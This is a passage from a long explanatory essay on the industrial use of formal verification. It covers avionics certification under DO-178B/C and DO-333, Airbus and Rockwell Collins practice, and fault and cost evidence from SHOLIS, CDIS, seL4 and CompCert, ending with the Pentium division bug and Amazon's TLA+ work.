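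Developers must also show that they have tested enough. At level A, their tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

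DO-178B had a good safety record. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements since the standard appeared. This does not cover errors in the requirements themselves, which were at issue in the later Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The standard was also expensive to follow, and some projects spent seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

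Under DO-178B, a company could offer proof only as an alternative method, and had to persuade the authorities that it was good enough. *Formal Methods in Aerospace* (Wiels, 2013) describes certification as a negotiation that lasts throughout the development of each aircraft. Proof was hard to fit into certification because most proofs concern the source code, whereas tests run the executable program. The usual measure of sufficient testing also could not be applied to a proof, which runs no code.

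American and European committees began revising the standard in 2005 and planned to finish in 2008. According to Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012), they meant to change the main text as little as possible and put new techniques in supplements. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) shows that the subgroup on formal methods included people from Airbus, Dassault, Rockwell Collins and the American and European regulators. The subgroup's supplement, DO-333, came out with DO-178C in late 2011. It allows formal methods to be "the primary source of evidence" for many objectives.

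### Which tests can a proof replace?

Under DO-333, a proof can replace tests of whether a program meets its requirements, for both normal and abnormal inputs. The developer must show that properties of the source code also hold for the executable program, and must meet four objectives that replace the usual measure of test coverage.

A small Airbus function shows what these involve. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues (2018), in *Formalise to automate*, describe a routine that checks whether a data transfer has finished. It must read a hardware register exactly once and return a result that depends on two bits:

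| Busy bit | Error bit | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | Busy |
| 0 | 1 | Transfer error |
| 0 | 0 | OK |

The first objective is to prove every requirement and justify every assumption behind the proofs. The second is to show that the requirements are complete. The three rows cover all four combinations of bits without overlapping. If an engineer had left out the second row, the proofs for the other two would still succeed, and the routine could return any value after a failed transfer.

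The third objective is to show that the code has no unintended data flow, such as a result that depends on an input not specified in the design. The fourth is to find code that serves no requirement. Tests reveal such code because they never run it, but a proof may succeed even if unreachable code remains. DO-333 therefore calls for a review or some other non-formal analysis.

Developers must still test the program on the real computer to check that the two work together. Souyris and colleagues add that these tests also find hardware faults, which is useful because a new aircraft often has new computers as well as new software. At Airbus, the high-level requirements were written in ordinary language, so engineers continued to test the program against them.

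### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus began moving formal tools from research into its software teams in 2001, before the new rules were in place, and from 2002 used a method called unit proof in place of unit tests. An engineer writes the low-level requirements of each C function as preconditions and postconditions. The code is produced in a separate step, and a tool called Caveat tries to prove that it satisfies those conditions. Airbus persuaded the authorities by showing, partly by proof and partly by review, that each set of properties was complete. Unit proof replaced some of the testing on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris write in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (2006) that unit proof was "quietly introduced" and left the overall development process unchanged.

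Other tools deal with questions that no unit proof covers. One calculates an upper limit on how long each task can take, so engineers can be sure the task finishes before the next one is due. Another calculates an upper limit on memory use. Both analyse the executable program, so they don't depend on the compiler.

To rule out run-time errors, Airbus tried the static analyser Astrée on a control program of about 200,000 lines with more than 10,000 global variables. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, report that each analysis took about six hours. The first analysis produced 467 alarms, and adjusting the settings reduced these to 327, which people had to investigate.

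The engineers could not skip any alarms, because one alarm can hide another. Suppose a whole number X lies between 0 and 10, and the program computes 1/X on two successive lines. Astrée warns only about the first line, because it treats a division by zero as stopping the program, so X must be at least 1 by the second line. An engineer who wrongly dismisses the first warning will not get a second. Astrée had done much better on the A340 program, producing no false alarms after its developers had adapted it to that kind of code.

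A proof about source code does not by itself show that the compiled program behaves correctly. At level A, developers normally have to trace the compiled code back to the source, which takes considerable work. Brahmi and colleagues report that Airbus's newer process avoids this by using a formally verified C compiler. The compiler's proof shows that every executable it produces behaves as the source does, so properties proved of the source also hold for the executable.

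By 2018 verification accounted for about 70% of Airbus's software development costs, and the company wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. Engineers now wrote their designs in formal languages, and tools generated either proofs or tests from these designs. About 90% of the code was suitable for unit proof, and engineers tested the rest, including assembly code. About 90% of the proofs were automatic once someone had supplied the loop invariants. Brahmi and colleagues, who built the system, expected to save 50% on the first two projects but had no firm measurements.

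Dassault reported a more modest saving for its Falcon business jets. Its engineers wanted to prove that abnormal inputs could not break a few hundred assumptions in the flight-control software, whose units averaged 50,000 lines. Sound static analysis proved about 85% of these assumptions, and theorem provers handled the others. Setting up the analysis took about a person-month, the same as one manual check, so Dassault saved no effort on the first release. Because the tools could repeat the analysis, Dassault saved roughly a person-month on each later release.

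### Ninety-eight errors in a display

Rockwell Collins, an American avionics maker, mostly used formal methods to find mistakes during design, which requires no concession from a regulator. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* begins with a microprocessor that the company and SRI worked on in 1993 and 1994 with NASA money. The proofs covered 11 instructions and took 308 hours per instruction. On a second, simpler processor, this fell to 38 hours, partly because the company could reuse earlier work and its own designers now wrote the specifications.

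The company's most productive use of model checking was on software that decides what appears on cockpit display panels. If a panel or a data source fails, this software must move the most important information somewhere the pilots can see it. The engineers checked 563 properties and found 98 errors. The largest of the five components had 1.5 × 10³⁷ reachable states, but nearly all its variables were either true-or-false or limited to a short list of options, which suits model checking.

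Rockwell Collins engineers had already designed their display software as a diagram in Simulink, a commercial modelling tool, and generated the code from it. A translator turned the same diagram into input for the model checker within minutes. By the end of the project, the developers were checking the model's properties after every change. The BAE Systems engineers who later tried formal tools on electronic-warfare software had no such model to check.

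All 98 errors were in early versions, so reviews and tests might have caught many of them later. But in another project, on software that selects a jet's flight modes, the model checker found 17 errors, and the company's engineers thought ordinary methods could have missed 13 of them.

The US Air Force also paid for a direct comparison of model checking and testing on flight software for a drone. One team wrote 62 properties and found 12 errors by model checking. A separate team spent almost 50% more time on testing and found none. However, Miller acknowledges that the testing was not comprehensive, and six of the errors were too minor to affect flight safety. Of the other six, one was a duplicate, three were features that nobody had written yet, and two were problems that led to changes in the requirements.

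The method worked less well in a later study of a similar drone, on software that uses floating-point numbers to calculate commands for the control surfaces. The engineers had to replace the floating-point numbers with whole numbers and lost some precision. They found five errors, but finding none would have proved nothing about the real program.

### Air traffic control and verified Rust

DO-178 covers software on board aircraft, but engineers have also used proof on air traffic control software. In 2011 NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, brought iFACTS into full operation at its Swanwick centre. The system predicts where aircraft will be up to 18 minutes ahead and warns controllers of possible conflicts. Praxis, by then part of Altran, specified it in the Z notation and wrote more than 200,000 lines in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof. The proofs mainly showed that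 the program had no run-time errors. They did not cover the accuracy of its predictions, which depends on winds, pilots and aircraft performance.

AdaCore, which now supplies SPARK's tools, announced in November 2026 that it would work with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University on Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct. Rust's compiler already prevents most memory errors, and Verus lets programmers prove that a function also computes the right result. *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust* (Barker, 2026) quotes AdaCore's product chief, Quentin Ochem, who, like Gavran, thinks AI is both increasing the demand for proof and making it easier. AdaCore sells proof tools, and the announcement names no aircraft that will fly with verified Rust.

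Ochem's second point fits what has happened elsewhere. In 2018, people doing unit proof at Airbus still had to write loop invariants and guide the harder proofs by hand. AI agents did that kind of work for the xv6 kernel. Airbus's low-level requirements would also give an agent a specification to prove the code against, something the BAE Systems engineers lacked.

### Why only in parts?

Metro builders and Airbus both replaced unit tests with proofs but kept testing the assembled system. On line 14, a chain of proofs led from the code up to a safety property of the whole component, whereas each Airbus proof showed only that a single function met its requirements. If one function returns a height in feet and another treats it as metres, every unit proof can succeed while the program gives the wrong answer. Souyris and colleagues were working on proofs for groups of functions to catch such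 mistakes, but said in 2009 that no affordable technique could prove that a whole avionics program met its requirements.

Part of the reason is the nature of the software. A flight-control program has no emergency brake to fall back on, as a metro's does. It has to keep calculating good commands from thousands of floating-point variables, and it is hard to define "good" in a few lines of logic. The B method was not suited to floating-point arithmetic or to requirements that are this hard to formalize.

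The companies also had a lot to lose by replacing their established process. Miller writes that once hundreds of engineers have learned a set of tools and the authorities have accepted the process, a company will change that process only for very compelling reasons. RATP gave its suppliers such a reason by asking for proof when it bought a new line. Aviation regulators allowed proof but did not ask for it, and manufacturers who hoped to spend less on verification pushed for it instead.

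DO-178's list of separate objectives suited that aim. A manufacturer could replace one activity, keep the rest of an approved process, and see whether it saved money. It could also give up on proving a difficult function without endangering the whole project. In Airbus's process, a file records whether engineers will prove or test each function, and they can switch from one to the other without changing the design. A team using B can't switch to testing partway through refinement, because one missing refinement proof breaks the link between the code and the top-level safety property.

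## Did proved software have fewer faults, and what did it cost?

Most figures on the benefits of proof come from companies describing their own projects. Line 14's software reportedly never needed a correction, and Airbus's engineers expected to halve some of their costs, but nobody built an unproved version of either system for comparison. CDIS, an air traffic system that used formal methods, is unusual because its developer let outsiders study the fault records.

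### Three thousand fault reports

CDIS gave air traffic controllers in London information about flights, weather and airport equipment. Praxis delivered the system, which had nearly 200,000 lines of C, in 1992. *Investigating the influence of formal methods* (Pfleeger and Hatton, 1997) uses about 3,000 CDIS fault reports to compare the modules that Praxis designed in formal notations with those it designed informally. Finney (1998) sets out the paper's figures in a thesis on measuring formal methods.

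| | Formal design | Informal design |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 102,000 | 78,000 |
| Faults per module in unit tests | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Changes per 1,000 lines before delivery | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Changes per 1,000 lines after delivery, to June 1994 | 0.58 | 1.61 |

Formally and informally designed code needed similar numbers of changes before delivery, but afterwards the informally designed code needed almost three times as many per 1,000 lines. About 3% of all changes to the formally designed code came after delivery, compared with 7% for the informally designed code. Reviews and tests therefore probably caught a larger share of the faults in the formally designed code.

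The design notation may not explain the difference. Praxis used formal design mostly for the critical modules, which it gave to its best developers. It designed the user interface informally, and people notice faults there early. Pfleeger and Hatton found no evidence that formal design alone produces better code. They found that the whole program, including the informally designed parts, had an unusually simple structure, so they thought this probably came from the formal specification.

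CDIS is also weak evidence about proof, because its engineers proved very little. But trying to prove the network design correct exposed a fault in how simultaneous processes interacted, which tests would not have found.

Even the overall fault rate depends on what counts as a fault. Amey, whose company built CDIS, gives 0.75 faults per 1,000 lines and calls this nearly ten times better than comparable systems. The changes in Finney's table come to about one per 1,000 lines, and the 273 problems that users and engineers recorded after delivery come to about 1.5.

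### Fifty faults against four

SHOLIS, the helicopter-landing aid that Praxis wrote for the Royal Navy, provides more direct evidence about proof. It compares sensor readings with stored safety limits and sounds an alarm when conditions exceed them. The specification was in Z and the program in SPARK, with about 27,000 lines of Ada and another 74,000 lines of annotations for the analysis tools. The project took 19 person-years and turned up 330 faults, according to King, Hammond and colleagues, in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*

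The engineers first wrote about 150 proofs for the specification, mostly by hand, filling 500 pages. Most were precondition proofs, which check that the specification allows some result for every input an operation may receive. Suppose an operation must add 1 to a counter, and an invariant says that the counter never exceeds 10. When the counter is at 10, no result satisfies both conditions, so the proof fails and the engineer discovers a missing case. For the code, tools generated about 9,000 proof obligations and proved 6,800 of them automatically.

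*The Value of Verification* (1999), an earlier version of the analysis, gives each activity's share of the faults and of the effort. The last column is the share of faults divided by the share of effort.

| Activity | Faults found (%) | Effort (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification | 16 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| System validation tests | 21.5 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.5 | 4 | 1.4 |
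| Integration tests | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Unit tests | 16 | 25 | 0.6 |
| Acceptance tests | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

On these figures, engineers found ten times as many faults per hour of specification proof as per hour of unit testing. But the specification proofs came first, when more faults were left to find. Code proof was at a disadvantage because it came after much of the unit testing, when fewer faults remained. The 1999 figures also include clerical errors, and nobody had graded the faults by severity.

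Another comparison from SHOLIS avoids the problem of order because both groups worked at the same time. Two engineers worked on the specification proofs while a separate team at Praxis used the same specification to write about 300 pages of system tests. Both groups had already reviewed the specification. With similar effort, the provers found 50 faults in it and the test writers found four. The difference is striking, even considering that the test writers' main job was to write tests.

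The mathematics did not reveal all 50 faults. In ten of the 32 that King and colleagues classify, the precondition itself was fine, and the engineers noticed the mistake because they had to understand the specification thoroughly to prove anything about it. At Darlington nobody could separate the value of the mathematics from the value of careful reading. The SHOLIS figures suggest that trying to write a proof is a good way to make people read carefully.

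Code proof mostly found run-time errors that could occur only in very unlikely circumstances. It also found one serious fault, a path through the program that broke a safety invariant. Once the developer understood the fault, he could put the system into an invalid state by pressing a few buttons. Unit tests found faults in two small but critical calculations whose rounding errors the proof tools could not handle.

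SHOLIS was one project, and its own developers did most of the analysis. It ran as a single process on a single processor, and King and colleagues doubted that they could have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system. In *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, Ladkin (2016) added that the figures were already old and that formal techniques had improved since.

### Was it cheaper?

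Amey makes a much bolder claim about the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Lockheed specified the software for its mission computer in tables and wrote the code in SPARK. Amey reports that the code had between a tenth and a hundredth of the faults in comparable flight software, and that development cost a quarter of what Lockheed had expected. Most of the saving was in testing. Tests at the strictest certification level are very expensive, and developers have to repeat them after correcting a fault. But Amey's company sold SPARK, and the saving is relative to Lockheed's estimate, not to a measured cost.

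The British defence ministry, which was buying the C-130J, paid for a more independent check, a static analysis of the aircraft's critical software after the developers had finished their own verification under DO-178B. Andy German and Gavin Mooney reported in 2001 that the SPARK code had about a tenth as many remaining errors as ordinary Ada code, which had about a tenth as many as C. The analysts found no significant difference between code at level A and code at the less strict level B. However, different companies had written these programs for different purposes. The developers who used SPARK had also already checked their code with tools that look for many of the same errors, so a low count was to be expected.

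IBM claimed that using Z on part of CICS, its transaction-processing software, had cut the cost of a release by 9%, and that customers had reported 2.5 times fewer problems in that part. Finney doubted both figures. IBM seems to have multiplied the difference in fault rates by a standard cost per fault, without recording what repairs actually cost. The customer reports covered only eight months, during which many customers had not yet switched to the new release. Customers also had more chances to find faults in the rest of the code, because much of it was old and heavily used, while all the code specified in Z was new or changed.

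Praxis offered to correct, at its own expense, any departure from the Z specification in a system that issues security certificates for smart cards. According to Amey, it had to correct only 0.04 faults per 1,000 lines. Praxis and its customer would have found it hard to agree on what the warranty covered without a precise specification.

Hall, who led the CDIS work, gives the usual explanation for such savings, which is that formal methods find mistakes early, when they are cheap to correct. The newsletter Computer Things, whose author teaches formal methods for a living, rejects the popular claim that a mistake is 100 times cheaper to correct in the requirements than in the code. It adds that there is almost no empirical evidence that formal methods make software cheaper to deliver.

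Other projects cost more than their engineers had planned. Finney describes one at GEC Alsthom, a railway signalling program with about 35,000 lines of Ada. The engineers left unproved about 10% of the proof obligations for the preliminary design and half of those for the detailed design, because the program could not be delayed any further. On an avionics project, work that should have taken six months took 18.

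### Two teams and a badge reader

To find out whether formal methods caused an improvement, researchers need the same system built with and without them. *Producing More Reliable Software* (Widmaier, Smidts and Huang, 2000) describes a rare attempt. Two companies wrote software for a badge reader that opens a gate when someone swipes a card and enters the right four-digit code. They had the same specification, budget and deadline. The customer wanted no more than one critical failure in 100 transactions, and had planted two faults in the specification to see whether the companies would find them.

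One company used a conventional process that assessors had rated level 4 on a five-level maturity scale. The other wrote a formal specification and generated the code from it automatically. The University of Maryland then ran 7,000 tests on each program.

| | Conventional | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 0 | 2 |
| Lines of C++ | 296 | 398 |
| Transactions without critical failure | 56% | 77% |

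Both programs fell far short of the target, though one company had called its code "100% reliable" and the other had assumed its own was correct and complete. The formal team did better mainly because it spent more than twice as long examining the requirements. But it consisted of two senior scientists, while the other company had assigned a junior engineer to a problem that turned out to be too hard for him. The formal team also ran out of time and never proved any theorems.

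British Aerospace set up a similar trial with a trusted gateway, a device that sorts messages by secrecy level. Two teams followed the same process, except that one also wrote formal specifications. In the first phase, that team's engineer asked about 60 questions about the requirements, compared with 40 from the conventional team, and found an exceptional case that the customer had left out. The conventional team missed this case, and nobody noticed until late in the project, when its program failed the formal team's tests. After a hurried repair, the conventional team's program processed 18 characters a second, while the formal team's processed 250. The trial was small, and the engineers in the design phase had different levels of experience.

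In a comparison of American students, those who had studied formal methods wrote more correct programs. But they had volunteered for the course, so they may have been better programmers to begin with.

Both industrial trials tested formal specification without any proof, so they don't show how much a proof adds once a good specification exists. Pfleeger and Hatton attribute the lack of evidence partly to the fact that people usually think about evaluating a technique only after they have used it, when careful measurement may no longer be possible. Figures on effort are no better, and *please measure verification burden* describes what proof companies know about the human effort involved as "Unprincipled anecdotes and massive confidence intervals on napkins". Companies have little reason to publish accounts of proofs they abandoned, so the published projects probably make proof look better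 than it is.

### Twenty-five person-years for a kernel

The seL4 kernel is the best-known example of a full correctness proof for a useful-sized program. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, the original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The group proved 7,500 lines of the C correct, using 200,000 lines of proof script, or about 27 for each line of C. The whole project, from design to proof, took about 25 person-years, including a good deal of new research and tool-building. The group expected a similar kernel to take less than half as much work.

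Proving the C code uncovered 144 faults, whereas testing had found 16. Klein, Andronick and colleagues state in *seL4* that this proof went no further than the C code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* describes the group's later proofs about the binary code and security, which the 25 person-years do not cover.

Lines of code per working day give a rough comparison with other projects. In the table, the figures for seL4 and SHOLIS are based on 220 working days a year. The table also includes Tokeneer, which controls entry to a secure room.

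| Project | Lines per person-day | What the engineers proved |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 1.6 | The C code does what the specification requires |
| SHOLIS | 6.5 | The critical code meets its specification; no run-time errors anywhere |
| CDIS | 12 | Very little |
| Tokeneer | 38 | Security properties; no run-time errors |

In the Tokeneer experiment, the US National Security Agency asked Praxis to rebuild part of an existing system and monitored the work. Praxis wrote about 10,000 lines of SPARK in 260 person-days. The agency's independent testers found hardly anything wrong, and after the agency released the code in 2008, outsiders found only a handful of faults. The experiment shows that a skilled team can prove useful properties of a small program quickly. But no second team built Tokeneer by conventional methods for comparison, and the people at Praxis were among the most experienced in the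 field.

We can't tell from the table how much effort proof takes, because a line of kernel code is harder to write than one of display code, and the projects counted their work differently. But the effort clearly depends on what the engineers chose to prove. SPARK's tools can generate the proof obligations for run-time errors without extra annotations, and on SHOLIS they proved 84% of these automatically. To prove seL4 correct, people first had to specify everything the kernel does.

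*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives several reasons why such proofs became feasible, including faster processors, more automation and developing code and proof together instead of verifying finished programs. All these costs date from before AI agents began to write most of the proofs.

### What slipped through

Some of the best evidence on faults comes from people who tried to break other people's proved programs. For three years, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had a bug. They reported more than 325 new bugs to developers (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*). Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and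 silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert, the compiler with a machine-checked proof, was among them, but the researchers found no bugs in its verified middle part, where all the others had bugs. They did find wrong code that came from its front end, part of which was unverified at the time. Its model of the PowerPC processor also left out a limit on the size of a number in one kind of instruction. Regehr, one of the researchers, recalls that by the time they finished the paper, they could not find any code-generation bugs in the latest version, despite using about six years of processor time to look for them.

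This comparison is fairer than most because outsiders ran the same random tests on every compiler. CompCert had one advantage, since it performs fewer optimisations than its main rivals and so has fewer opportunities to go wrong. Still, random testing is good at finding bugs in optimisations, and it found none in those that CompCert's developers had proved correct.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, which store data across several computers and which research groups had proved correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results, but none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the operating system. One proof, for example, assumed that the network would never deliver the same message twice,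 but the real network could. Three bugs were in specifications and two in the verification tools, one of which could report success after the prover underneath it had crashed.

Sorted by cause, the faults look like this:

| System | Specification | Tools and models in the trusted base | Unverified code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOLIS | No mention of swapping circuit boards during operation | Bug in the compiler's optimiser | Rounding in two calculations |
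| CompCert | – | Missing limit in the processor model | Front end |
| Three distributed systems | 3 bugs | 2 bugs | 11 bugs |

The SHOLIS engineers found all the faults before the system entered service. They switched off the compiler's optimiser, which made the code slower. Because they had proved that run-time errors could not occur, they could also turn off the compiler's checks for them and recover the lost speed.

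Nearly all these faults were at the edges of the proofs, which suggests that the proofs were sound. So an engineer with a limited budget would do better to test the code around a proved component than to retest the component. Fonseca's count can't show how many bugs the proofs prevented, because nobody wrote unproved versions of the same three systems.

### When the requirement is wrong

None of this helps if a program meets a requirement that is itself dangerous. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in rain and a shifting wind. The pilots, expecting a crosswind, had banked the aircraft slightly, so the right wheels touched down first. The software allowed reverse thrust only when the aircraft was on the ground, which it worked out roughly like this:

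on the ground = left leg compressed AND right leg compressed

The left leg did not compress until about nine seconds after the right one touched. The spoilers, wing panels that help slow an aircraft, could also open if the wheels were turning fast enough, but the wheels were sliding on the water. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a bank, and two people died.

The rule was meant to prevent braking in the air, which can be fatal. In 1991 a thrust reverser opened on a Boeing 767 in flight over Thailand, killing all 223 people on board. The Airbus designers also had to guard against failing to brake on the ground, but their formula dealt much less well with that danger. A proof would have shown only that the program applied the formula correctly. The investigators put most of the blame on the crew's decisions, but Airbus and Lufthansa later changed the condition so that less weight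 on the wheels would satisfy it.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated the nose was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019 a sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. The two crashes killed 346 people. MCAS had done what its requirements specified. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds.

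Formal methods might have helped here if engineers had applied them to the whole aircraft. If they had modelled a faulty sensor and included a requirement that no single fault may cause repeated nose-down commands, the proof would have failed. New York's Flushing line benefited from this kind of modelling. But somebody would have had to write down that requirement, and an engineer who thought of it could have objected to the single sensor without any proof.

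### Hoare's question

By the mid-1990s Hoare himself thought the early warnings about unreliable software had been exaggerated. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he pointed out that telephone exchanges worked very well on tens of millions of lines of code, almost none of it proved. He also cited MacKenzie's count of deaths, but put those from software errors at "only ten or so", about a third of MacKenzie's figure.

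Hoare answered that programmers had learned to work like other engineers. Managers made designers defend their decisions to experienced colleagues before a project could continue. Good companies treated a failed test as a sign of a fault in how they wrote programs, and corrected both the method and the program. Programmers also built in large safety margins. Telephone companies, for example, ran programs that looked for suspicious entries in the system's tables and reset them to safe values, which lengthened the time between crashes from hours to months.

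Ordinary debugging had also worked better than Hoare had expected. He compared bugs to two kinds of mosquito, one vicious and quick to bite, the other gentle and unlikely to bite at all. Programmers soon find and remove the first kind of bug and can live with the second. If users of a large, stable system report 100 new errors a year, and each would recur only once in 5,000 years, the system must contain about half a million such errors. At 100 a year, removing a fifth of them would take a thousand years. Hoare thought that suppliers and customers would often do better to leave them alone.

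He also gave the theory of proof some indirect credit. Researchers studying how to prove programs correct had helped show why some ways of writing them are easier to reason about, and programmers had adopted these without doing any proofs. Type checking, which programmers rely on every day, is an example. A compiler that rejects an attempt to add a number to a name has checked a small property of the program for every input.

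Hoare's explanation fits systems that people use in much the same way every day and that can tolerate an occasional failure. It fits security less well, because an attacker will look for faults that ordinary use rarely triggers and trigger them deliberately. It also doesn't fit software that must almost never fail. Hoare said that the telephone companies' method of resetting suspicious data could hardly be recommended for air traffic control.

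He suggested a narrower role for proof than he had once hoped for. He thought researchers should look for the most critical parts of large systems, such as the rules that coordinate simultaneous processes, where an error can escape tests for years and then cause a very costly failure. The CDIS engineers had found such a fault a few years earlier, when they tried to prove their network design correct.

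## Why did most of industry stay away, and do its reasons still hold?

Hoare explained how software companies managed without proof. Since about 1990, researchers have been asking engineers the separate question of whether companies had considered proof and turned it down, but most of the engineers they reached already used formal methods.

In *Seven Myths of Formal Methods* (1990), Anthony Hall of Praxis, who later led the CDIS work, disputed beliefs that he thought were discouraging companies from using formal methods. He denied that the methods raise the cost of development, need highly trained mathematicians, put off customers or suit only safety-critical systems. He also denied that they are all about proving programs, since he thought most of the benefit came from writing a specification. Hall based his arguments on the experience of Praxis, which sold formal methods.

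*Verification and Formal Methods* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) reviews the surveys that followed. In 1993 Austin and Parkin analysed 126 replies to a questionnaire. Most respondents had written formal specifications but proved little. Austin and Parkin thought that many of the obstacles would come with any change of process, but they also noted that nobody had shown that the methods paid for themselves. In the same year Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston published their study of twelve industrial projects, including Darlington and SACEM, none of them much larger than 300,000 lines. They found that regulators gave companies an important motive to use formal methods, and that there was no generally accepted way to estimate their cost. By 1996 Robert Glass thought that academics saw formal methods as inevitable and practitioners saw them as irrelevant.

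For their own survey, Woodcock and colleagues collected questionnaires on 54 projects, a number that rose to 62 in the published version. About nine in ten respondents reported better quality. Of those who reported an effect on cost, five times as many reported savings as reported higher costs. Woodcock and colleagues call the sample "highly biased", because they chose projects they already knew of and relied mostly on people who had worked on them.

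Two larger surveys appeared in 2020. Hubert Garavel and colleagues asked 130 experts what was holding formal methods back. The most common answer was engineers' lack of training, followed by tools that weren't professionally maintained and a poor fit with companies' development processes. Mario Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler questioned 216 people who worked on critical systems in Europe and North America. The respondents intended to use formal methods more than they had in the past, but found them hard to use and saw skills and large systems as the main difficulties.

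Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) give the most detailed answers in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*. They interviewed 30 people with experience of proving programs and analysed 29 of the interviews.

| Point raised | Interviewees (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Verification is most useful for critical software | 22 |
| It needs well-defined requirements | 11 |
| Cost compared with benefit is a barrier | 10 |
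| The proof may not be achievable | 9 |
| Widely used code is a better candidate | 8 |
| Non-experts are hard to persuade | 6 |
| Code that rarely changes is a better candidate | 4 |

Of the 30, 27 were students or senior researchers, and 17 had helped develop tools they used. They had good reason to praise the method, which makes their complaints more convincing. One called it "ridiculously expensive", and another said that for most companies it made no sense except in specific cases.

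None of these samples can show what share of companies use proof, or how many tried it and gave up. They are better evidence of what slows down willing users than of why others never started.

### Six reasons for staying away

Cost is the reason people give most readily. A proof like seL4's took years, and a manager could not estimate its cost in advance or point to measured savings elsewhere.

A shortage of skilled people raised the cost further. The review by Woodcock and colleagues cites Bloomfield and Craigen, who found in 1999 that some successful projects had needed a "heroic" effort because the theories and tools were immature. A company that trained two specialists could lose both to another employer and be left with proofs that none of its remaining staff could change.

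Poor tools were a nuisance, since many came from research groups that supported them only when they had time. But they probably explain less of industry's reluctance than engineers thought, because Craigen and colleagues found that good tools had been neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

Changing requirements are a more basic obstacle. If a shop changes its discount rules every week, someone has to revise the specification and repair the proof just as often. Brugger and colleagues found that maintaining proofs as the software changes was a major barrier with no mature solution.

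The remaining two reasons concern who pays for a fault. Software licences usually disclaim liability, so a company that ships a fault often pays for a patch while its customers bear the rest of the loss. Customers also rarely asked for proof, and even defence ministries that had written it into their standards often bought systems without it. Buyers have little reason to pay more for a proved program if they cannot tell it from an unproved one.

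Intel and Amazon are a good test of these reasons because both adopted formal methods without a regulator or government customer telling them to.

### Five missing entries in a table

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. For example, it gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

The Pentium divided much as people do on paper, one digit of the answer at a time, but in base 4 and with digits from −2 to 2. At each step it had a remainder r, looked up the next digit q in a table, and replaced r with 4r − qD, where D is the divisor. This works only if r never exceeds two-thirds of D in size, because all the digits still to come can contribute at most

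2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3

This condition is an invariant. If r is at most (2/3)D, then 4r is at most (8/3)D, and choosing q = 2 brings the largest remainder back to (2/3)D. Five entries in the Pentium's table should have held a 2 but were missing, and the chip read them as 0. The remainder could then stay as large as (8/3)D, which was too large for later digits to correct.

Intel calculated that about one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong. A tester would therefore need about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which would take about ten months on a simulation of the unfinished chip that performed 1,000 divisions a second. Anyone trying to prove the invariant for every table entry would have got stuck at the missing ones. Within two years, several research groups had machine-checked proofs of dividers of this kind.

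Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed the accuracy. After a public outcry it offered them to everyone and set aside $475 million to cover the cost. It then used formal verification much more widely. In 2009 Roope Kaivola and colleagues reported that for the part of the Core i7 processor that executes instructions, they had made proof the main method of checking and dropped the usual coverage-driven tests. The work took about twenty person-years. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, that is $4 million, less than 1% of what the division bug had cost.

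This calculation favours proof because Intel could not patch a chip after selling it and made millions of copies of each design. The requirement was also unusually clear. A published standard defines floating-point division, and it does not change with customers' requests.

### Amazon checks its designs

In 2011, engineers in Amazon's cloud division began using a cheaper method. They wrote models of their designs in TLA+, a specification language, and ran a model checker on them. Chris Newcombe and colleagues described the results in 2015. In the database DynamoDB, the checker found a bug that could lose data after a sequence of at least 35 steps of failures and recoveries. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed it.

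The skills problem turned out to be smaller than the surveys suggest. Newcombe and colleagues reported that engineers, including new recruits, could learn TLA+ and get useful results in two or three weeks, although they used a model checker, which does not require anyone to find a proof. Newcombe's group also avoided words like "formal" and "verification" when recommending TLA+ to coworkers, and spoke of debugging designs instead.

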